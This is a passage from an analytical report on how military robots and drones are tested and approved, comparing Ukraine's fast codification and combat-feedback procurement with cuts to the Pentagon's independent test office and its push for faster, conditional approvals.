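Russia then invaded Ukraine, but it seems not to have sent the Uran-9. Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, found no verified combat use there since 2022, and Ukrainska Pravda writes that the vehicle has disappeared from view. But UNITED24 Media's *Russia floods front lines in Ukraine with 20 types of ground robots*, which summarises a study by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, lists the Uran-9 among the systems now in use at the front. The first two accounts are more likely to be right, because Ukrainska Pravda also drew on StateWatch's work and could place only one of Russia's pre-war robots in the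 war, the Uran-6, which clears mines. If the Russian army has left the Uran-9 out of a war in which it badly needs robots, its commanders presumably don't think much of it. Even a repaired Uran-9 might do badly there, though, because small drones now attack any vehicle that moves near the front.

### How a Ukrainian robot gets approved

A Ukrainian workshop that builds a small tracked robot to carry ammunition may first deal with the state through Brave1, a government body set up in 2023 that gives grants to defence start-ups and introduces them to military units. The workshop can also test its prototype for free on a military range through Iron Testing Ground, a project that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes in *An application for the codification of a new model of weapon*.

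The workshop may also lend the robot to a frontline unit before official approval. The makers of Plyushch, a one-ton robot with a ten-metre mast for reconnaissance and radio relay, did this, according to UNN's *Ministry of Defense officially approves 'Plyushch' ground drone for use*.

The next step is codification, the procedure by which the ministry approves a model for supply to the armed forces. The workshop submits five documents, including a test programme and a test report, as set out in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Codification of military equipment samples*. A commission reviews them and, if it is satisfied, the robot gets a NATO stock number and is added to the military's equipment lists. The ministry promises to finish within ten days if the papers are complete, according to its *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. This does not include the time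 the workshop spends on its own tests.

Ukraine's government loosened the codification procedure for military products on 2 March 2026. Makers no longer need the state to confirm an urgent need for their product, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko. They also approve their own technical specifications. When the military buys an unmanned system, the maker's certificate of quality is now enough, with no further state inspection, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defence changes approach to codification and speeds up arms procurement*.

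The number of approved models has grown quickly, even allowing for the different periods in the ministry's figures:

| Period | Ukrainian-made drone systems | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60 | 9 |
| 2024 | Just over 280 | Full-year figure not found |
| 2025 | 320 by the end of July | 60 in the full year |
| January–August 2026 | 565 | 86 |

The latest row comes from *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The earlier drone figures come from Ukrinform's *Over 140 new models of drones have been authorized for operation* and *Over 40 new unmanned aerial vehicles approved for use by Defense Forces* (2025), and the 2025 ground-robot total comes from Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026).

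The ministry approves more than two drone systems a day, so it cannot be running anything like an American operational test on each. It states in *Since the beginning of the year, the Ministry of Defence has codified* (2026) that every model approved in the first half of 2026 had proved itself "under rigorous testing conditions". But it publishes no pass marks, and a maker that writes its own specification can write one that is easy to meet. Codification is therefore best understood as permission to sell, and the harder test comes when soldiers decide whether they want more of a system.

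### Buying what worked

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence does much of the buying centrally. It contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots in the first part of 2026, almost double the 2025 total, according to Bodnar (2026), *Since the start of 2026, the Ministry of Defence has procured more*. Units can also buy unmanned systems and parts directly, UNN reported in *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front*.

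A third way is to earn them. Units submit video of successful strikes and receive electronic points, which they can spend on equipment from an online catalogue. By December 2025 they had bought 160 ground robots this way, according to *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* (Rozouvan, 2026). A crew whose drones keep failing will spend its points on another model, so repeat orders work as an unwritten exit criterion, set by the people with the most to lose from a bad choice.

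Repeat orders do not help with a product that nobody has used yet, and Ukraine has had trouble with such products. In April 2026 the government adopted a trial scheme to end what the country's anti-corruption agency (NACP) called the "unsystematic and uncontrolled" arrival of new products in combat units. The Ministry of Defense may now buy a small innovation quickly and give it to units for combat testing, and the units then decide whether it works in practice, according to NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement of defense innovations* (2026). The ministry had also begun to base its drone requirements on battlefield data and to spend most of the money on models with demonstrated results. In *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement following NAPC recommendations*, the agency says it hopes this will make it harder to lobby for a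 favourite model.

In July 2025 Brave1 opened Test in Ukraine, a scheme in which foreign companies send their products and train Ukrainian soldiers to use them. The soldiers try the products and report back. This gives the companies evidence they could not get at home, but if the reports go only to them, later customers may hear only about the successes.

### Terminal guidance: who steers the last stretch

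A soldier flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching live video from its camera. The radio link tends to fail near the end of the flight, because jammers protect the target and trees and hills block the signal as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target while the video is still clear. Software on the drone then tracks the target in the image and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres without the link.

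The most quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who in 2025 put the success rate at about 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with this kind of software. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need almost seven drones for each hit without the software, and between one and two with it.

It is much less clear who counted the hits, and the figures don't come from a published trial with a known number of launches. They could partly reflect better pilots, easier targets or less jamming. Germany's HX-2 also locks on to a target by itself, but its leaked hit rate of 36 per cent is about half the rate expected from these figures, though its maker disputes that number. Terminal guidance very probably helps, since it removes a common cause of failure, but nobody outside the units and companies can say by how much.

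A unit could test the software's effect cheaply by flying 40 identical drones at similar targets and tossing a coin before each launch to decide whether to switch the software on. If the true hit rates were 15 and 75 per cent, the unit should expect about three hits in 20 flights without the software and 15 in 20 with it. A gap that wide would almost never arise by luck.

The drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because a person picks the individual target. Ukraine does not appear to have published a rule on how the pilot must confirm the target, how long that choice stays valid, or what the drone should do if smoke hides the target. As with Germany's Virtus, nobody can call the drone off once jamming has cut the link. If an ambulance then pulls up next to the tank, the software may switch from the tank to the ambulance. Testers could recreate this situation on a range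 with two remote-controlled cars.

Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands and cannot be jammed, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026) reports that these and copter-type strike drones dominated approvals in the first half of 2026. The cable limits the drone's range and can snap or catch on something, but where it works, it is clearly the better solution for human control.

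### What combat can measure

War provides a large number of trials as well as a real enemy. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Ukrainska Pravda had counted 22,000 over three months in the spring. A fault that affects one mission in 1,000 would appear about 25 times in a month like August, but might take years to appear on an American test range.

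Someone has to record the failed launches as well as the hits. The points scheme rewards hits captured on video, and crews have little reason to film a drone that fell in a field. Suppose one model scores 40 hits from 200 launches and another scores 25 from 50. The first has more hits on video, but it hits only 20 per cent of the time, while the second hits half the time. Crews that have flown both will know that the second hits more often, but a ministry that counts only hits will miss this.

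Lost robots cause a related problem, survivor bias. Engineers can repair an overheated motor and change the design if the robot comes back, but if it vanishes on the way to a trench, nobody may ever learn whether it hit a mine, lost its link or got stuck in mud. The engineers then spend their time on faults that robots survive, which may not be the most important ones.

Counts of losses have the same problem. By the spring of 2026, the open-source project Oryx had found pictures of 69 destroyed Russian ground robots and 247 Ukrainian ones. Ukrainska Pravda argues that such losses are inevitably caught on video, and concludes from the gap that Ukraine uses robots much more. The mission figures suggest this conclusion is probably correct, but it is doubtful that every loss is filmed. Ukraine would hardly need 22,000 new robots in a year if it had lost only 247 since the invasion, even if its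 fleet is growing fast.

Combat results also go out of date. Russian ground robots used to rely on Starlink satellite terminals, which gave them a stable connection at any distance. In February 2026 most Russian units lost access. They went back to radio, using relay stations and drones to extend its range, and in a few cases a soldier climbed aboard and drove. A robot that had performed well in January could be almost useless in March, even though the machine itself had not changed. Combining results from the two months would be misleading, so units need to date their results and record what jamming they faced. Approvals for radio-controlled weapons in this war should also expire.

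Internal Russian documents obtained by Ukrainska Pravda show that careful records are possible. For two newer robots, the Kurier and the Bogomol, they list overheating, electronic failures, poor movement in rain, and trouble with cameras and batteries. One document gives an average distance of 3 km per robot per week, which suggests that most operate far behind the front, so a low loss rate would not necessarily mean they are tough.

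Evidence from Ukraine transfers poorly to some other wars. The front there moves slowly, and many crews have had years of practice. A navy in the Pacific or an army advancing 50 km a day would face different distances, jammers and targets, and would have to use newly trained operators. Combat in Ukraine is good evidence that a motor will survive mud elsewhere, since mud is much the same everywhere. It is weaker evidence that radio links will work in another war, and weaker still that software will recognise targets there.

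This doesn't mean armies should keep robots away from the front until the data are tidy, but a unit could improve the data a great deal by logging every launch with the date, the model, the weather, the type of target and the result, including "unknown". That should be easy in an American "combat evaluation" of 14 robot dogs. It is much harder for a brigade under attack that uses hundreds of drones a week, and the failures most worth recording will often happen on the days when logging is hardest.

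### When a less reliable robot is good enough

Ukraine wants robots to take over all front-line supply work, in areas where, according to Ukrainska Pravda, a person would almost certainly not survive. These robots should be compared with the soldiers who would otherwise go.

A robot can fail often and still be worth using, as some invented figures show. Two soldiers carry supplies to a forward position on foot, and each has a 3 per cent chance of being killed or wounded per trip. Over a hundred deliveries, that means six casualties on average. A robot that gets through 60 per cent of the time needs about 167 attempts to make a hundred deliveries. If every failure destroys a robot worth $15,000, the losses come to about $1 million. Almost any army would pay that to spare six people, and American law on urgent needs allows commanders to make the same trade. At a success rate of 20 per cent,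 the losses would rise to $6 million and the troops would wait through five attempts on average for each delivery, though even that might be worth it if the walk is dangerous enough.

The argument depends on the robot being cheap. Russian planners also discussed treating the Uran-9 as expendable, but Bendett told Janes in 2021 that they would have to find a role in which losing such an expensive vehicle would not strain the budget. Ukraine's small supply robots are much easier to treat as expendable than the Uran-9, a 12-tonne vehicle with a cannon.

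Whether to deploy a robot also depends on what happens when it fails. When a supply robot breaks down, its owner loses the robot and some ammunition. If it is carrying a wounded soldier, a 60 per cent success rate leaves 40 casualties in every hundred stranded in the open, so it should do the job only if a stretcher party would do worse. A strike drone that misses wastes its warhead, but one that follows the wrong vehicle may kill the people it was sent to protect. Danger to soldiers is a good reason to accept a robot that often fails to finish its mission, but a much weaker reason to accept one that may turn its gun on them or drive around armed for an hour and a half with nobody in control.

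## The Pentagon's test office: fewer testers and faster approvals

In Ukraine, the soldiers who use military robots do much of the evaluation themselves. In the United States, an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is supposed to check major weapons before the services buy them in quantity. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Over the following year and a half, the Pentagon issued several orders to get weapons, especially robots, to troops faster.

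### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

The armed services run their own operational tests, and a service that has spent years developing a weapon usually wants to keep it. Congress created the test office in 1983 because of concerns that the services were testing weapons badly and that lawmakers were not getting the information they needed, according to Senator Warren's office (2025). The Senate backed the idea by 91 votes to 5. The scandals behind the vote included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's test failures, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The office's director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so the service buying a weapon has no authority over the office's assessment of it.

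The services' test agencies still do most of the testing, and the office monitors the programmes on its oversight list. GAO counted 265 entries on that list in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later.

The office's findings can embarrass a service, which a demonstration seldom does. In its report on fiscal 2025, the office found that a new Navy jammer performed at least as well on test ranges as the one it replaces, but was too unreliable for operational missions. A new anti-radar missile succeeded in one test out of three. FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports* adds that the office does not expect the missile's formal operational test until after the Navy has declared it ready for initial use.

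The office has published fewer findings on autonomous systems. Its AI publications appear to be mostly guidance, such as its 2024 manual. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, which matters more now that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force.

### The cuts of May 2025

Hegseth's memorandum of 27 May 2025 cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 uniformed staff and one senior leader. Counts of the earlier staff differ, partly because some posts were vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people in all, 82 of them civilians. The memorandum also ended most contract support, which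 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* puts at another 100 to 200 people.

Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems, and he expected to save $300 million a year. His first reason has some merit. The services have their own test agencies, the law does not require the office to oversee everything that was on its list, and GAO found in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes. The saving is substantial but small compared with the cost of what the office checks. Over ten years it would total $3 billion, about an eighth of 1 per cent of the $2.4 trillion that the Pentagon plans to spend on its most expensive weapons.

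GAO also found that the office could no longer oversee testing as well as before. The remaining action officers, the staff who assess individual programmes, each had more programmes to cover, and some were covering kinds of warfare they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor had managed it. Hegseth had removed nearly all the senior civilians, whose rank had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes and made its criticism harder for them to ignore.

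By January 2026 the number of authorised civilian posts had risen to 45, but the recovery was uneven. The group for space and strategic weapons, cut from 14 posts to three, was back up to nine. The group for land warfare, which presumably covers ground robots, had been cut from 19 to four and had risen only to five. The office has taken a third of the programmes off its list but still has almost four for each authorised civilian post, compared with about two before the cuts.

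The action officers told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They have an interest in a bigger office. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case, but undocumented faults are hard to confirm before they hurt someone.

### What Congress has done about it

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The administration's next request, for fiscal 2027, would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported. Like "appropriate levels of human judgment", "enough" is a weak standard because the department that has to meet it also interprets it. A minimum number of staff would have been easier to enforce, although it is a cruder measure.

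GAO also suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring the office to oversee middle-tier programmes, and consider whether the director has enough say over the office's staffing. Congress had already given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programmes. In February 2026 its oversight list still included only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Action officers feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

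Lawmakers have limited the office's authority but have also proposed adding to its duties. The fiscal 2026 act also created the test pathway on which the director cannot insist on approving tests in advance. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would give the smaller office new duties for autonomous weapons. In early December 2026 it was unclear how much of the proposed budget cut would take effect.

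In the summer of 2026 the office's annual reports also disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked for the reports to be made public again. The Pentagon had moved them to an internal network, saying adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details and identify American weaknesses, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which summarises an article in Responsible Statecraft.

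AI is good at this kind of compilation, so the concern is reasonable for future reports, but it is a poor reason to withdraw 25 years of reports that any adversary could already have copied. The watchdog group POGO has since posted an archive of them. The law requires the director to give Congress a version of each report that can circulate without restrictions, which Warren and Norcross take to mean that the public should see it too. The Biden administration also tried to restrict the reports but backed down under public pressure.

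### Three audits

In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the methods that leading companies use to develop products quickly. Auditors read the policies of the Pentagon and the services, visited three test organisations and examined documents from eight programmes. They looked for four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, getting continual feedback from users, and using digital twins, which are virtual copies of a machine that engineers update with data from the real one. The policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted them.

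The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation would have required the Navy to include continuing input from users in its test plans. The Navy replied that its policy already directed programmes to work with the fleet, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. Warren and Norcross wrote that by August 2026 the Pentagon had not addressed any of the 13. The audit mainly reviewed paperwork, and a test centre with poor rules may still have good testers. According to the audit, programmes often blame testing for delays when the tests have only shown that the original plan was too optimistic.

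The July 2026 audit supports that explanation. GAO collected documents and questionnaires on 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes: 75 major programmes, 23 on the middle tier and six that had yet to start. It found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Military Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that some had not reached the proof-of-concept stage. Programmes that GAO reviewed were finishing the middle tier without anything a service could field. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," said Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapons purchases.

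The sample leans towards expensive weapons, so the share of immature technology among small robots could be quite different. But at least one robot, the Navy's MQ-25, had similar trouble. This drone, which flies from aircraft carriers, will be ready for initial use two and a half years late, and design changes after testing could delay it further. Cancelling those tests would not have fixed the design. The Pentagon agreed to require mature technology at the start, or to develop immature technology separately.

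The third audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 14 October 2026 and examined how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, out of 378 that the department had reported. Three officials did not know about monitoring, and four had requirements that did not match the responsible-AI tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, according to KJZZ.

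A team that has identified risks has at least looked for them, so that last answer is not necessarily bad news. The other four teams may have safer projects or may have looked less hard. Most teams had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage. GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to the other 368. Even in a random sample, a result of three out of ten would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true share.

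The audit's findings about the central office do not depend on the survey. In February 2026 the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

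Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. He is clearly right about monitoring, at least, because the same records show whether a camera has begun to mistake trucks for tanks or to miss tanks.

### The orders to go faster

On 7 November 2025 Hegseth ordered an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. GAO lists four instructions on testing in his memorandum: modernise the infrastructure, reduce oversight, adopt an adaptable approach and streamline the requirements. Better ranges and instruments should speed up testing without weakening the evidence. Reducing oversight saves time only where oversight was causing the delay. GAO had not assessed whether the new orders would solve the problems it found.

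Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that by July 2026 Hegseth had also created a single manager for unmanned systems. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone work under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, on leave from running the Pentagon's unit for commercial technology, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems.

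A memorandum of 30 November sets the project's deadlines, and none of those published concerns testing. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, propose a commander by 7 January and have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary laws.

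The manager's office is also supposed to try a new way of buying robots that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Much of this resembles what GAO recommended.

The worry is that an organisation set up to get robots into use quickly would also decide whether they are ready. The National Law Review expects the manager's office to handle developmental testing, and a joint task force for autonomous warfare to handle operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate committee's own proposal for a robotics command would give that command operational test authority.

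The services face a similar temptation, but their test agencies are separate from the offices that buy the weapons. A robotics command could likewise separate its testers from its buyers, so that the testers' careers do not depend on the buyers. It could also let the Pentagon's test office inspect the raw data. The published plans do not appear to settle either point.

### Approval with conditions

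The most specific of the new orders is an October 2026 memorandum on weapons that stop drones. Besides setting the ten-day target for legal reviews, it directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the unit that asked for the weapon notifies the defence secretary's office. Anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to the announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

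That announcement mentions no matching requirement to explain an approval. An official who is unsure and short of time will find it easier to approve. Requiring a page of reasons for either decision would remove this bias with little extra work, and would give investigators a record if something went wrong.

Conditional approval is a good idea if the conditions are real. Suppose testers have tried an automated anti-drone gun only over empty desert. An official could approve it for 90 days at two remote bases, require a person to authorise every shot, and have the crews log how the software classifies each friendly aircraft that passes. If the software classified 299 friendly aircraft and called none of them hostile, the official could be 95 per cent confident that it would call fewer than about 1 per cent of them hostile in those conditions. Whether that is good enough for a busier base would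 depend on the traffic and on how reliably the crew catches mistakes.

Without such a target, a temporary approval tends to become permanent. After 90 days the base relies on the gun, and nobody wants to remove it while drones are still coming. The official should therefore decide at the start what result would end the approval, and should also let it lapse if the crews have not collected the data.

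The memorandum also bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible for a gun mount or a battery, because a second service would learn very little by repeating the same tests. It is less clear how the rule applies to a retrained model. Officials may need to test the model to find out whether retraining has created a new risk, but the rule discourages testing until they have identified one.

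Testers could deal with most of this by keeping a hidden set of several thousand recordings, including friendly aircraft and birds, and running every new version of the software on it overnight. If the errors stayed below a set limit, the old approval would stand. Otherwise, the service would have to carry out a new review. Testers would need to add recordings from the field regularly, or software that passed might be safe only against older drones.

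### Whether speed and independent checking conflict

Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risk of moving too slowly on military AI outweighs the effects of "imperfect alignment". The case for this view is strongest when people are already under attack. If drones kill soldiers at a base every month while a weapon that could protect them is still being tested, the delay leads to deaths, and a test office that ignores those deaths will ask for too much evidence.

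Some invented figures show how to weigh the two risks. Suppose an anti-drone gun would save one soldier's life a month at a base, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a software fault will make it shoot down a friendly helicopter with 20 people aboard. A full test would take six months and be certain to find the fault. A two-week test that concentrates on friendly helicopters would find it four times out of five.

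| Choice | Deaths while waiting | Expected deaths from the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field the gun at once | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Complete the full test first | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Do the two-week test, then field | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

On these figures, the reformers are right that the full test leads to more deaths than it prevents. But the short test is better than no test, even if the fault is much more likely. If the chance of a fault were 50 per cent, fielding the gun at once would lead to ten deaths on average, compared with 2.5 with the short test. The rest of the testing can continue after the gun is in use, which is the sensible version of conditional approval.

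The two-week test is useful only if it checks for the dangerous fault. A manufacturer with a contract at stake, or an officer with a fielding deadline, has a reason to spend the two weeks shooting at drones because that makes a better video. An independent tester has less reason to leave out the helicopters. Independent testing therefore matters most when time is short, and it need not take long. The Army's test command needed only five days for Skyhammer, though it mostly reviewed documents.

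There is also little sign that the Pentagon's test office was the main cause of slow deliveries. The office oversees only about one in seven middle-tier programmes, so if it were the main cause, these programmes should have been quick. GAO instead found them struggling with technology that was not ready. This is weak evidence, because GAO looked at the most expensive programmes, which the office is more likely to oversee.

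Faster testing makes it harder to gather enough evidence about rare faults, because observing 299 engagements takes longer than an afternoon. Simulation and field logs can supply some of the missing evidence, but checking them requires engineers, statisticians and uninterrupted access to the data.

The cuts may even slow some purchases, because the law still requires the director to approve the operational test plan of every major programme. With fewer staff, each officer has more plans to read and must either take longer to get through them or read them less carefully.
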